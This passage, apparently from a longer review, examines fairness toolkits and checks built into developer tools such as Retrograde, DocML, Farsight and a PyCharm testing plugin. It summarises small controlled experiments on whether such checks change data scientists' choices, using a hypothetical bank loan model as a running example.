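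### Interpreting and explaining the results

Toolkit vocabulary can confuse people before they get any results. A participant in the tutoring study found Fairlearn's "CorrelationRemover" more intuitive than AIF360's "DisparateImpactRemover". Other participants wanted to know why to use a measure before reading how to compute it. A result such as 0.2 is also hard to interpret without knowing what counts as a serious gap in lending or tutoring.

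Charts can make practitioners more comfortable with a toolkit, but they can also give false confidence. One participant was uncomfortable with a toolkit that was "doing something to the data" out of sight, and relaxed after seeing the Fairlearn dashboard. But in a 2020 study of interpretability tools, which show what influences a model's predictions, Kaur and colleagues saw data scientists trust charts they didn't fully understand and explain away the model's suspicious behaviour.

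The developer then has to explain the result to people who may never have heard of fairness measures such as equal opportunity. One survey respondent said business colleagues wanted something "intuitive and meaningful", and the more complicated measures are neither. Others asked for reports they could circulate inside the company or show to customers. A clear explanation could make the next check more likely, since 22 of 24 survey respondents said demand from stakeholders was important in deciding whether to test for fairness.

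### Deciding what to do

Even when the bank understands the gap, it still has to make the hardest decisions. It might collect better data, change the model, apply different approval thresholds, or stop using the model for some loans. Toolkits include methods for some of these repairs, which change the data, the training or the predictions, but they can make the model less accurate. One participant in the study by Balayn and colleagues worried about how the public would react if a company admitted to altering some of its model's decisions to even out results between groups.

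The developer often can't make the choice anyway. Participants in the same study said they could point out possible harms, but whoever requested the model had the final say on using it. Fairness specialists work under such limits too. In *Pragmatic Fairness*, Smith, Burke and Fiesler (2025) interviewed 21 experts about the business constraints on fairness evaluation and argued that earlier research had often assumed ideal conditions.

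### Would easier tools mean more box-ticking?

Anyone who now installs a fairness toolkit, learns its vocabulary and adapts it to a project probably wants to know whether the model is fair. The main objection to making checks easier is that people who don't care about the result would run them too. Suppose 10 of the bank's 100 data scientists run fairness checks today, and eight of them think hard about the results. With a one-click check, perhaps 60 would run it and 20 would think hard about the results. The number of careful checks would rise from eight to 20, and the number of careless ones from two to 40.

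Whether the bank would be better off depends on how it uses the careless checks. If it only files them away, they do little damage. But if managers take all 60 as proof of fairness, they may not question some unfair models that they would otherwise have questioned.

Some evidence supports the objection that easier tools would encourage careless use. In the study by Balayn and colleagues, uncritical use was most common among newcomers, and an easier tool would attract many more of them. One experienced participant expected people to misuse fairness measures as they had misused older measures of accuracy, which were "just thrown at random" into their work. Another said that for many companies fairness was already "just a small checkbox". Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues accept that designers face a real dilemma in making toolkits quick enough for busy people without encouraging irresponsible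 use. However, neither study compared an easy tool with a difficult one, so neither shows how much carelessness the extra ease would cause.

The usual reply is that a tool can explain what a measure means and when it applies. Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues suggest warnings that appear when a developer is about to make a common mistake. If a developer deleted the sex column, for example, the software could warn that other columns might carry the same information. It could also describe each measure in terms of the decision, such as "of the people who would repay, what share in each group gets a loan?", and prompt the developer to record a choice before seeing any results.

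There is some reason to think this would work. One newcomer in Balayn and colleagues' study said the interviewer's mention of proxies made them realise that protecting some variables didn't completely remove the bias. A short, timely question corrected the first of the two errors. Participants in general also started thinking about their choice of measure once the interviewers asked about specific uses.

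But an interviewer is harder to ignore than a message on a screen, and practitioners don't always pay attention to the warnings already in Fairlearn. The ten participants who had learned about fairness through researchers or colleagues from other disciplines all judged measures by how well they suited the particular use, while about half of those who had learned mainly from code looked at every measure without considering its meaning. People who seek out such conversations may be more thoughtful to begin with, but the difference is still a reason to doubt that written guidance is enough.

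Guidance should help most with honest mistakes. It would do less to stop a developer who just wants the model to pass, and a clear explanation of five measures might even help that developer find the most flattering one. To prevent that, the bank would need to choose the measure in advance and have someone else read all the results.

### What moving the toolkit would change

Building the toolkit into the developer's notebook would reduce some of these frictions much more than others.

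| Friction | Effect of building the toolkit in |
|---|---|
| Finding a tool | Largely removed for the developer, though someone still has to choose and maintain it |
| Obtaining demographic data | Unchanged if the data don't exist or the developer may not use them |
| Choosing a measure | Easier with good guidance, but still a judgement about the particular decision |
| Fitting existing code | Largely removed for the types of model that the tool supports |
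| Interpreting the output | Easier with plain wording and margins of error |
| Explaining it to colleagues | Easier if the tool produces a readable report |
| Deciding what to do | Mostly unchanged |

Building fairness checks into everyday tools would most reduce the obstacles that developers meet first, so many more people could get as far as seeing a result.

But convenience may matter less than participants in the tutoring study suggested. Voria, Lambiase and colleagues (2024), in *From Expectation to Habit*, surveyed 181 people in the software industry about why they used fairness toolkits. People who expected a toolkit to be useful were more likely to intend to use it (standardised coefficient 0.47, where zero means no relationship). The coefficient for ease of use was 0.06, too small to distinguish from zero. Habit had the strongest association with actual use, at 0.54.

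Ease may still matter despite these figures. Voria and colleagues gave priority to respondents who already knew fairness toolkits well, so the survey probably missed many people who had given up on installing one. It's also unsurprising that people who describe using toolkits as a habit use them often, but this result offers some support for putting a check at the same point in every project, where developers could get used to running it.

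The result on usefulness is less encouraging for a purely technical solution. The theory behind the survey defines usefulness as the belief that a tool will improve a person's performance at work. If a data scientist's manager looks only at accuracy and delivery dates, even a fairness toolkit that is easy to open may do little to improve how their work is judged.

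## How checks are built into developers' tools

Most fairness toolkits can't measure anything until a developer has trained a model. By then the developer has decided which records to delete, how to fill gaps in the data and which columns to use. Harrison, Bryson and colleagues (2024), in *JupyterLab in Retrograde*, argue that data scientists become unwilling or unable to reconsider these choices.

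Suppose that many of the bank's applicants from group B have no recorded income, and the data scientist deletes every incomplete record. Estimating the missing incomes instead would take a few minutes on the first afternoon. Three weeks later, the same change would mean giving up a model that seems to work, retraining it, repeating the tests and telling a manager that last week's accuracy figure no longer holds. An early check can therefore lower f, the burden of a repair, as well as c, the effort of checking, in the earlier formula.

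But an early check has less information. It can reveal the missing incomes, but not whether the finished model will turn away good applicants. It may also flag a column that the data scientist was going to drop anyway. The argument about timing therefore supports checking at several points more than moving a single check earlier.

In *SuperNOVA*, Wang, Munechika and colleagues (2024) reviewed 163 tools that display interactive charts in computational notebooks and noticed that researchers were increasingly using notebooks to promote responsible AI. One reason they give is that practitioners often lack incentives for this work, so researchers try to make it as easy as possible, although this doesn't change the incentives. The other is that data scientists share notebooks with designers and managers, which could put a fairness result in front of someone with more authority.

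### How Retrograde traces the data

Harrison and colleagues built Retrograde, a free extension for JupyterLab, a popular program for writing and running notebooks. Whenever a data scientist runs a block of code, Retrograde receives a copy of the code and inspects the tables in memory. It recognises commands from two common libraries, pandas (for handling tables) and scikit-learn (for training models). The most important commands are `read_csv`, which loads a file; `fit`, which trains a model; and `score`, which tests it.

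The difficult part is comparing results by group when the table no longer includes each person's group. A simplified version of the bank's notebook shows how that information gets lost.

```python
# Cell 1
df = pd.read_csv("applicants.csv")
y = df["repaid"]
X = df.drop(columns=["repaid", "race"])
X_train, X_test, y_train, y_test = train_test_split(X, y)
model = LogisticRegression().fit(X_train, y_train)
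model.score(X_test, y_test)

# Cell 2
df = pd.read_csv("older_applicants.csv")
model.score(X_test, y_test)
```

The data scientist removes race before training, so `X_test`, the set of applicants held back for testing, has no race column. After cell 1, the data scientist can still look up each applicant's race, because pandas keeps the original row numbers and `df` still holds the original table. Cell 2 then reuses the name `df` for a different, older file, so row 57 of `df` is now a different person. If the older file is at least as long as the original, looking up race by row number will return a value for every test applicant without any error message, but the values will belong to other people.

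Retrograde deals with this by numbering the versions of each table and recording earlier ones in a database. It also builds a graph of which version came from which. Programmers call this kind of record data provenance. When the data scientist calls `score` in cell 2, Retrograde follows the graph back from `X_test` to `X` and then to the first version of `df`, which had a race column. It then matches the test applicants to their rows in that version and calculates the model's results for each group.

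Harrison and colleagues describe the matching as brittle, although they found that simple rules based on row numbers and shared columns worked well in practice. Matching by row number could fail if a data scientist deletes some rows and renumbers the rest. Shared columns don't help much if two applicants have identical entries, or if the data scientist has converted incomes to a different scale.

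The version record is approximate too. Retrograde identifies a new version by its column names, data types and length, so filling in blank incomes may not register as a change. It also doesn't analyze the code inside functions. If the notebook contains `df2 = clean(df1)`, Retrograde treats `df2` as derived from `df1`, even if the function didn't use `df1` and loaded another file.

Wrong matches could be worse than no answer. If the software assigned races to the bank's 1,000 creditworthy applicants more or less at random, each group's approval rate would appear to be about 86%, hiding the 20-point gap. If a tool can't match rows reliably, it should display a warning and leave out the comparison.

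### Retrograde's five notes

Retrograde uses this information to produce five kinds of note. An orange alert appears at the side of the screen, and clicking it opens the note in a new tab. The data scientist can keep working without opening the note.

| Note | When it appears | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Protected columns | The data scientist loads or changes a table that seems to contain them | Columns that may record characteristics such as race or gender |
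| Missing data | The table has gaps that are associated with a protected column | Which groups have more missing entries, and in which columns |
| Proxies | The data scientist loads or changes a table with protected columns | Other columns that are correlated with the protected ones |
| Model report | The data scientist calls `score`, and Retrograde can trace the test data to a protected column | Error rates and other performance measures for each group |
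| Counterfactuals | The data scientist calls `score` | How the model's decisions change when one or two columns change slightly |

Retrograde looks for protected columns by applying simple rules to column names, such as "gender", and to sample values, such as "M" and "F". The data scientist can correct the result, which three of the other notes depend on. If the bank stored race as a number from 1 to 5 in a column called "seg2", the rules could easily miss it, and the data scientist might take the lack of warnings to mean there was no problem.

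The missing-data note would appear if group B's incomes were missing unusually often. Retrograde's threshold is a p-value of 0.2 or less, which means that chance alone would produce a pattern at least this strong up to one time in five. This is looser than the 0.05 researchers more often use, so it catches more real problems but also raises more false alarms. With ten incomplete columns and two protected ones, there are 20 comparisons, so about four would trigger a warning even if none of the gaps were related to race or gender. At 0.05, about one would.

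To find proxies, Retrograde tests each ordinary column against each protected column, choosing a statistical test to suit the type of data. It can detect that loan length is related to race at this bank because it doesn't rely on a list of known proxies. But it tests columns in pairs, so it can miss two columns that reveal race only in combination. In a very large dataset, it may also flag correlations too weak to matter.

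The model report is closest to an ordinary fairness toolkit. It includes recall, which for the loan model is the share of creditworthy applicants it approves. The report would show 90% for group A and 70% for group B. It also includes precision, the two kinds of error rate, and the F1 score, which combines precision and recall.

The counterfactual note reports how many decisions change in each direction when applicants' data is altered slightly, rather than comparing groups. Retrograde randomly raises or lowers each applicant's figure in a numerical column by up to half the column's standard deviation, a common measure of spread. If the standard deviation of income were $20,000, each income would change by up to $10,000. A model that often changes its decisions after such small alterations, especially to columns that should hardly matter, may be treating similar people differently.

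The notes contain few recommendations and no verdict on whether the model is fair. Harrison and colleagues looked for short, practical advice on repairs that would suit people who aren't fairness experts, but found none they thought would apply generally. For example, what to do about a proxy depends on why it is correlated with race and whether the bank has a good reason to use it. This restraint seems right, but it leaves someone like Ben, who didn't know what to do about a gap, with much the same problem.

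### Writing a model card beside the code

Documentation has a similar timing problem, because someone who fills in a model card months after choosing the data may no longer remember why they chose it. Bhat and colleagues designed DocML, another JupyterLab extension, so that data scientists could write the card while building the model.

Clicking a button in DocML opens a panel of model card sections next to the notebook. Pointing at a section's title shows a short description of what belongs there, and links lead to good examples, some from Bhat and colleagues' audit of published cards. When the data scientist chooses to edit a section, DocML creates a text cell for it in the notebook. The panel displays that cell's contents, so there is no separate copy to fall out of date.

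When the data scientist exports the finished card, DocML lists any sections that are still empty. This check is modest, since a section containing only "n/a" doesn't count as empty, but it alerts them to sections they may have overlooked.

DocML also links sections of the card to the relevant code. It recognises common commands for stages such as cleaning data, training and evaluation, and users can correct its guesses or add links themselves. Suppose the card says that the bank excluded loans under $1,000, but a colleague later changes the limit in the code to $5,000. A reviewer can jump from the card's section on data cleaning to that code without scrolling through the whole notebook, but still has to notice that the numbers differ. Bhat and colleagues took the idea from safety-critical software, where regulators often require developers to show how documents and code correspond.

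### Showing harms while someone writes a prompt

Retrograde and DocML suit data scientists who train a model on a table of data. Many people now build applications by writing prompts (instructions) for an existing language model. They may have no dataset of their own and never call `fit`, so Retrograde would have nothing to examine.

In *Farsight*, Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) designed a tool for people who write prompts. They first interviewed ten Google employees who wrote them. Of the six without expertise in responsible AI, none usually thought about possible harms while writing prompts. One software engineer avoided compliance tools such as checklists unless they were compulsory. The researchers therefore wanted a tool that would appear without users having to look for it.

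Farsight adds a small symbol to the page where the developer writes prompts, and updates it each time the developer runs one. It converts the prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning, and compares it with the embeddings of more than 3,000 news reports in the AI Incident Database to set the alert level. It uses two cut-offs, 0.69 and 0.75, to sort the reports into irrelevant, remotely relevant and moderately relevant. The symbol shows the number of reports in the two relevant categories and becomes more noticeable as the alert level rises.

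Clicking the symbol opens a sidebar with the most relevant headlines. Below them, the sidebar lists possible uses that a language model has generated for the application, each with an example of harm. It separates intended uses, uses in high-stakes fields such as medicine, and deliberate misuse.

A developer who wants to go further can open a diagram that branches from the application to its uses, then to the people involved and the harms they might suffer. The language model adds each new set of branches when the developer asks. The developer can rewrite or delete any of them, rate how severe a harm is, and export the results to discuss with colleagues. Some boxes contain only a question, such as "increased labor?", to encourage developers to think of harms on their own.

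The alert level measures how closely a prompt resembles past news, not how dangerous the application is. A harmless prompt for summarising articles about self-driving car crashes could match dozens of reports, while an application that could hurt people in a new way might match none. Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues acknowledge that measuring an application's social risk is an unsolved problem and present the comparison as a rough substitute. Farsight also doesn't help developers reduce the harms it shows them.

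The ten interviewees, four of whom were experts in responsible AI, preferred the features that required more involvement. They rated adding and editing possible uses 4.2 out of 5, the warning symbol 3.3, and an animated assistant like Microsoft's old Clippy 2.8. But the symbol is the only part that reaches a developer who doesn't intend to think about harms. Nahar and colleagues suspect that using language models to generate examples of harm works better for people who are already motivated, which is partly why they tried more surprising stories.

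### Tests for language-model applications

Harm stories help teams imagine what might go wrong, but teams also need to test for it. In *In-IDE Toolkit for Developers of AI-Based Features*, Sokolov, Gasparian and colleagues (2026), who work at JetBrains, describe a plugin for PyCharm, the company's program for writing Python code. The plugin is meant to make testing a language-model application feel more like testing ordinary software. In a JetBrains survey of developers, 58% said they tested AI features by hand, and only 23% said they built automated evaluations with specialised tools.

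When the developer clicks "Run", the plugin records each step the application takes, including its calls to the language model. The developer can save any of these runs as a test case and correct the expected answer. The plugin can then run all the saved cases against the current version of the application and score the answers with a standard measure, a second language model or the team's own code. Developers can start without a dataset, because they build one from examples they were trying anyway.

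Sokolov and colleagues wanted to help developers check quality, but a team could use the same method to check fairness. For the bank's customer-service chatbot, the team could collect questions from native English speakers and from people who learned English later, then compare the average scores for the two groups. The team would have to think of this comparison and find suitable questions. If it used a second language model as a judge, it would also need to check that the judge didn't favor one style of English.

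The plugin saves the test cases as files in the project, so colleagues can review them and keep them with the code. Many software teams run their tests automatically each time someone changes the code, and reject any change that fails. The bank could do this with its loan model by rejecting any version with an equal opportunity gap of more than five points. No one would have to remember to run the check, and a later change couldn't undo a fix without anyone noticing.

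However, the test needs enough people in each group. Suppose a new version approves 90% of creditworthy applicants in both groups in the long run. On a test set with 800 creditworthy people from group A and 200 from group B, chance would produce a gap of more than five points in either direction only about one time in 30. With 80 and 20 people, a gap that large would appear nearly half the time, and developers would soon rightly distrust the test.

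### Generic or computed warnings

The simplest check is a fixed message such as "Have you compared results across groups?" It takes almost no work to build, works with any model and needs no demographic data. It also contains no claims about the model that could be false. But the message is the same for a harmless model as for a discriminatory one, so developers have little reason to read it more than once.

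A warning based on the developer's own data is harder to dismiss. For example, it could show a bank that its model refuses 30% of good applicants in group B and 10% in group A, which the bank may not have known. But the software needs the right data, and it can be wrong. It can also fail to give a warning when one is needed, as when Retrograde doesn't recognise a column that contains race.

Computed warnings also tie a tool more closely to particular software. *SuperNOVA* notes that tools built as Jupyter extensions don't work in Google Colab, another popular notebook program. Among the tools it reviewed, those that worked with more notebook programs tended to be more popular. A simpler check might therefore reach more data scientists at a company where they use several programs.

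Farsight and the stories from Nahar and colleagues fall between the two. Both use a description of the application but don't measure how it behaves. This makes them useful before any data exist, when developers can still change the application's purpose. However, they can suggest possible problems but can't show that these problems are real.

### Checks that developers can ignore

Dong and colleagues classified 23 tools for responsible data science, including Retrograde, DocML and Farsight. Users could see all 23 tools and could ignore any of them. Most came from *SuperNOVA*'s collection of notebook tools, so the sample shows what researchers tend to build but would probably have missed a company's own system for blocking the release of untested models.

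There are good reasons to let developers ignore a check. They may know a warning is mistaken or have dealt with the problem elsewhere. Dong and colleagues also suggest that people who choose to follow advice are more likely to adopt it as their own standard, whereas people who comply under pressure may stop when nobody is watching.

The case for blocking is strongest when a mistake could do serious harm. Dong and colleagues call for more checks that users can't ignore in such settings, giving the example of models that predict whether someone will commit another crime. Blocking would also reach people like Carla, who would close an optional note.

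False alarms waste much more time when warnings block work. If each of the four chance warnings in the missing-data example stopped work for 15 minutes, the data scientist would waste an hour. People learn to click through such warnings as fast as possible. A company could reduce this problem by letting work continue after most warnings and blocking only at release. It could then require either a result or a written reason for not having one, though someone would still need to read the reasons.

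### Throughout the work or at the end

A check that runs throughout the work can catch a problem while it is easy to fix, but it interrupts people more often. In early trials of Retrograde, data scientists felt overwhelmed when the notes on protected columns and proxies appeared together, so Harrison and colleagues delayed the note on proxies until people had finished exploring the data. Data scientists also train many models that they soon abandon. Retrograde produces a report for each one they test, although most will never be used to make decisions about people.

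A single check at the end avoids these interruptions and examines the model that people will actually use. It can also be more thorough, because the developer runs it only once. But it comes when the developer has the most finished work to lose.

Early notes could point out missing records, protected columns and likely proxies for them, and a final test could measure the model's results by group. Of the 23 tools that Dong and colleagues classified, 17 supported the analysis stage, which includes building models, but only seven supported preparing the data. Tool builders have so far done less for data preparation, where the argument about choices becoming harder to change applies most strongly.

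### Cards that write themselves

DocML leaves the writing to the developer. Google's Model Card Toolkit, released in 2020, instead added performance statistics to a model card directly from the code. Bhat and colleagues found only one project on GitHub that used it. They suspect that it saved effort on the easy sections but gave little help with intended uses or ethical concerns, which software couldn't determine from a model's results.

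Language models can now draft those sections too. CardGen, an earlier system described in *MetaGAI* (2026), retrieves information from a model's files and associated papers and turns it into a card. *MetaGAI* provides a larger set of examples for testing such systems. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (Toma, Grewal and Bezemer, 2026) presents two tools. MCTidy rearranges an existing card into standard sections, and MCGenie writes a new one from a model's files and papers.

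MCTidy has the easier task and did it well on 48 cards from Hugging Face. In a typical case, it lost 4.5% of the pieces of information in the original and put material in the wrong place in 1.9% of sections. It rarely invented content, and when it did, this was mostly in certain sections, so an author would know where to look.

Of the cards MCGenie produced for the same 48 models, 26 had no factual errors. The others typically had one inaccurate section, often because the language model had speculated or cited a source that didn't support the statement. The generated cards resembled the originals least in sections that required interpretation, such as caveats and recommendations.

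These results probably overstate how well the tool works. Toma and colleagues chose popular models whose cards had at least 1,000 words, and MCGenie relied heavily on the research papers that accompanied them. The bank's loan model has no such paper. Comparing generated cards with existing ones also can't detect information missing from both. If the original developers never tested their model by group, a generated card that omits the subject will still seem accurate.

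Newer language models would probably make fewer mistakes, and one with access to the bank's data could run the missing comparison. Automatic drafting also helps when documentation would otherwise be left blank, as it is for many models on Hugging Face, because even an imperfect draft gives the developer something to correct.

The objection to generating model cards automatically is that writing the card is supposed to make the developer think. A data scientist who has to name the people a loan model might harm may realise that nobody has checked how it treats applicants with short credit histories, but can approve a fluent generated paragraph without noticing the gap. Dong and colleagues make a similar argument for deliberately limiting automation. Of their 23 tools, 12 had no automation and eight had a low level, meaning that the user still made or confirmed the decisions.

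Having software write the documentation removes a good deal of reflection if the developer would otherwise have written a careful section, but none if they would have left it blank. A sensible compromise is to let software fill in dates, data sources and test results, and to ask the developer specific questions about uses and harms. But a developer in a hurry can paste those questions into a chatbot, and a reviewer may not be able to tell.

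## Controlled experiments with embedded checks

Data scientists who choose to use a fairness tool may already be more careful than their colleagues, so comparing users with non-users reveals little about the tool's effect. Experimenters can avoid this problem by assigning the tool at random. Only a few experiments have done this with embedded checks, and the largest had 51 participants.

### A loan model with hidden problems

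Harrison and colleagues tested Retrograde, their notebook extension, in an online study that took each participant about two hours. They screened 4,771 people on Prolific, a website where researchers find paid participants, and only 207 qualified. Forty-two of these completed the study, along with nine freelancers from another site, and each received $80. Almost all had a degree or a job in a field related to programming, though they weren't necessarily senior data scientists.

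The participants had to build a model that would grant or refuse loans with "no human oversight or intervention". They had instructions to take the same care as they would at work, but no criteria for fairness or accuracy. Harrison and colleagues invented the data on a past lender's decisions and deliberately included several problems. The lender had approved 60% of white applicants and 13% of Black applicants. Its rule didn't refer to race, but race influenced applicants' incomes, ZIP codes and types of loan. Income was also often missing for women whose loans the lender had approved, so deleting every incomplete record would remove many of these women from the data.

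Seventeen participants saw Retrograde's notes while they worked, and 17 saw no notes. The other 17 saw all the notes together when choosing a final model, and could still change earlier decisions.

| What participants did (out of 17) | No notes | Notes at the end | Continuous notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used race or gender in the final model | 12 | 11 | 5 |
| Used ZIP code in the final model | 9 | 11 | 8 |
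| Deleted all rows with missing data | 15 | 13 | 11 |
| Estimated missing values | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| Merged inconsistent labels | 8 | 7 | 5 |

The last row isn't evidence against the notes, because the only inconsistent labels were in the race column, such as "Black" and "African-American", and people who had dropped that column had no reason to fix them.

Harrison and colleagues ran no significance tests because their groups were so small. Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples, gives a rough check on the largest difference, 12 against 5. Of the 34 people in those two groups, 17 used race or gender. If the notes made no difference, the same 17 would have done so anyway, and chance alone put 12 of them in the group without notes. The probability that exactly k of them would land in that group is

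C(17, k) × C(17, 17 − k) / C(34, 17),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from n. Adding the results for k = 12 to k = 17 gives 0.019. Equally uneven splits in the opposite direction are just as likely, so the p-value is about 0.04.

That is below the usual threshold of 0.05, but the table has five outcomes. With five independent outcomes, at least one p-value would fall below 0.05 by chance alone about 23% of the time. A common correction divides the threshold by the number of outcomes, which gives 0.01, and the result does not meet that stricter threshold. None of the other differences between these two groups has a p-value below 0.2.

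A real effect still seems likely, because one of the notes addressed exactly this decision and several participants said the notes had changed their minds. The share of people using race or gender fell from 71% to 29%, but the size of the effect is very uncertain, since a 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from about 10 to 72 percentage points.

The groups differed less in awareness than in behaviour. Seven people who saw no notes said that using race or gender was a problem, compared with eight who saw notes at the end and ten who saw them throughout. One person who used race in the final model admitted that this "can't be exactly fair". Like Ana, some of these participants may have needed a reminder while they were still deciding. But one participant who had seen the notes from the start kept the protected columns because they improved accuracy.

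None of the 34 people who worked without continuous notes calculated their model's results by group or looked for demographic patterns in the missing data. If the bank's data scientists behaved the same way, even a check that half of them ignored would lead to more comparisons than they make now.

### Did the models treat people more equally?

Harrison and colleagues also compared each model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, across racial groups. The average gap between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring groups was 0.33 without notes, 0.23 with notes at the end and 0.19 with continuous notes. A t-test on the published averages and standard deviations gives a p-value of about 0.001 for no notes against continuous notes, so a difference this large would be unlikely by chance alone. The models' average performance was similar in all three conditions.

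But an F1 gap can appear even when a model has identical error rates for every group. Suppose a model approves 65% of the people the past lender approved and 20% of the people it refused, whatever their race. Its F1 score would be 0.73 for white applicants and 0.44 for Black applicants, entirely because the lender approved 60% of white applicants and 13% of Black applicants.

The gap in recall, or equal opportunity gap, changed much less. It was 0.31 without notes, 0.29 with notes at the end and 0.25 with continuous notes. A difference as large as the one between 0.31 and 0.25 would arise by chance about one time in three.

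Even a recall gap of zero would be weak evidence of fairness here, because the data record whether the lender approved people, not whether they repaid. A model that copied every past decision would have perfect recall for both groups but still approve only 13% of Black applicants.

### Ten minutes to build a mortgage model

Li and Toxtli-Hernández (2026), in *Eliciting Fairness via Micro-Ethics Embedded Interfaces for Machine Learning Workflows*, tested a simpler check on people without data science expertise. They recruited 48 people in the United States and analysed results from 34, excluding 14 who failed attention checks or didn't follow the instructions. Participants used a web page that imitated automated model-building software. They selected features, picked one of three algorithms and trained the model. They had ten minutes to get the best accuracy and F1 score they could on 10,000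 real mortgage applications.

Half the participants saw only how well their model performed. When anyone in the other half ticked race, gender or ethnicity, text below the list warned that these fields could introduce bias. After training their model, this half also saw a simple chart of the share of correctly approved applicants in each group. They could ignore both the warning and the chart.

| Average per participant | Performance only | Warning and chart | p-value |
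|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive features in the final model (0 to 3) | 2.35 | 1.12 | 0.002 |
| Equal opportunity gap | 0.142 | 0.047 | 0.003 |
| Usability score (0 to 100) | 72.1 | 68.0 | 0.27 |
| Moral acceptability of own model (1 to 7) | 3.60 | 3.05 | 0.09 |

Li and Toxtli-Hernández calculated the equal opportunity gap by finding the largest difference between groups for each of race, gender and ethnicity, then taking the largest of the three. The gap fell from about 14 percentage points to 5, a large improvement for such a simple check. The results for the first two outcomes would also remain statistically significant after correcting for testing four outcomes.

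Everyone in the second group got both the warning and the chart, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The warning identified the boxes to untick, while the chart let people try several models and see which had the smallest gap. A company that copied only the warning might get much less benefit.

Li and Toxtli-Hernández don't report how accurate the two groups' final models were. Accuracy matters because a model that approves everyone has no equal opportunity gap but is useless for deciding on mortgages. As in the Retrograde study, the data recorded lenders' decisions, so a small gap meant that the model reproduced past approvals equally well for each group of applicants.

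The check may have reduced usability. The average score was 4 points lower with the warning and chart, with a 95% confidence interval from a drop of nearly 12 points to a rise of about 3. The researchers also excluded 29% of the people they recruited. If the check affected who followed the instructions, the remaining participants in the two groups may not have been comparable.

### A short story or a toolkit

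In their 2026 experiment, Dong and colleagues worked with 12 data scientists, each with at least five years' experience. The recruitment messages didn't mention responsible data science. Each participant built two models while sharing their screen, in sessions of about an hour held at least a day apart. One model predicted credit risk, and the other predicted income, supposedly to help a state government allocate housing aid.

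Everyone used an ordinary notebook for the first session. In the second, the instructions for six people chosen at random included a short story to make them think about fairness. The version for the credit task described discrimination by lenders and cited research on women receiving worse offers than comparable men. The other six used a notebook plug-in for the fairness toolkit Aequitas, which checks a finished model for bias and displays the results visually.

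The researchers looked for 12 responsible behaviours. These are the results for seven of them, with the average total.

| Behaviour (number of people out of six) | Before story | With story | Before Aequitas | With Aequitas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explored groups in the data | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Used a fairness-aware training method | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Checked predictions for bias | 0 | 4 | 0 | 6 |
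| Corrected predictions to make them fairer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Compared several models | 0 | 4 | 1 | 6 |
| Tuned the model's settings | 1 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Went back to revise earlier steps | 0 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Average total out of 12 | 2.8 | 5.7 | 3.7 | 8.2 |

Both groups improved a lot, but they always used the ordinary notebook first. By the second session, participants knew the format and may have worked faster, leaving more time to compare models and tune settings. Those are good habits in any project, but only five of the 12 behaviours were specifically about fairness. These five account for about one of the 2.8 points gained with the story and about two of the 4.5 gained with Aequitas.

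People also earn points for a bias check that Aequitas largely performs for them. Without that item, the gain with Aequitas falls to about 3.5 points. Four of the six people who had read only a story checked for bias, which is more impressive because they had no special tool and no one had checked in the first session.

Dong and colleagues measured unfairness with the false discovery rate, the share of a model's positive predictions that are wrong. They divided the disadvantaged group's rate by the other group's, so a ratio of 1 means the two groups' rates are equal. In the bank loan example, 26% of approvals in group B go to people who would default, compared with 5% in group A, so the ratio is about 5.

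With Aequitas, the average ratio fell from 2.45 to 1.18, a statistically significant change. With the story, it fell from 2.05 to 1.65, which could easily be chance in such a small group. This suggests that motivated people still benefit from a tool that shows them where the problem is. But the groups differed in other ways. Everyone who used Aequitas was a man, while three of the six people who read the story were women, and all three women said they could relate to the disadvantaged group.

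With Aequitas, participants' average rating of mental demand rose from 1.7 to 3 on a seven-point scale, and their average rating of effort rose from 1 to 2.8. The story had no significant effect on either rating. Some of the extra effort may have gone into thinking about fairness, which is the purpose of the tool, and some into learning an unfamiliar program.

Accuracy didn't change significantly in either group, though six people per group is too few to rule out a meaningful loss. Average accuracy was around 60% throughout, which is surprisingly low, since in the standard versions of both datasets a model that gave everyone the more common answer would be right at least 70% of the time. Fairness gains in such weak models may not carry over to a model that a bank would use.

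### Adding ethics to a model card

Bhat and colleagues tested DocML, the extension for writing a model card beside the code, with 16 people who had used notebooks and shared at least one model. They randomly chose eight to use DocML. All 16 received a notebook and an incomplete model card that contradicted the notebook in three places. They spent about 20 minutes choosing between two models and improving the card, then another 20 building a new model and updating the card.

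Three of the eight people with DocML added information about ethics, compared with none of the eight without it. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.2 for this difference, so chance could explain it. A technical fault also kept one of the three from using DocML until the end of the second task. The additions were useful. One person discussed how the model might affect two specific groups, and the other two recorded that the model used race and ethnicity.

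DocML didn't help people find mistakes in the model card. Participants who had it fixed nine of the 24 planted contradictions, and those without it fixed ten, even though seven of the eight people with DocML used its links to the relevant code. The DocML group was also learning a new tool in little time.

Bhat and colleagues acknowledge that their lab study couldn't properly test nudging, because they had just told every participant about model cards, including those without DocML. That reminder probably made the groups more alike than they would be at a company where nobody had mentioned model cards for months. But people who have just watched a tutorial about a tool may also pay more attention to its prompts than they would at work.

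### Reminders, advice, data and incentives

A far larger earlier experiment compared reminders with other remedies, although it didn't involve an embedded check. In *Biased Programmers?*, Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020) studied about 400 machine learning engineers. Most were taking a training course at a large research university, and 60 were freelancers with nearly four years' experience on average. Each had to predict the maths scores of 20,000 people from the kind of biographical details found on a job application.

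The researchers randomly assigned the engineers to four groups. One group received representative training data. The other three received data that misrepresented who was good at maths. Of these three, one got no help, another got a plain reminder that the data might be biased, and the last got the reminder plus a short, jargon-free guide to correcting the problem.

The engineers' incentives also varied. *Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill and Dell'Acqua, 2019), the trial's public registration, describes two pass marks and two levels of extra credit for students, assigned at random within each condition. Freelancers competed for prizes and bonuses. All these rewards depended on accuracy for a representative population, so correcting the biased data could improve an engineer's grade or pay.

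Better data did the most to reduce bias. About a third of the benefit arose because engineers with representative data worked longer and responded more strongly to incentives. An extra hour of work was also more productive with good data. Fairness checks may also work better with good data, since a bonus for closing the loan gap won't achieve much if the bank has almost no data on good borrowers from group B.

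The reminder improved accuracy, mainly by reducing the variance of the predictions and not their bias. Bias here means a consistent error in one direction, while variance measures how widely predictions scatter around their average. For the average squared error,

error = bias² + variance.

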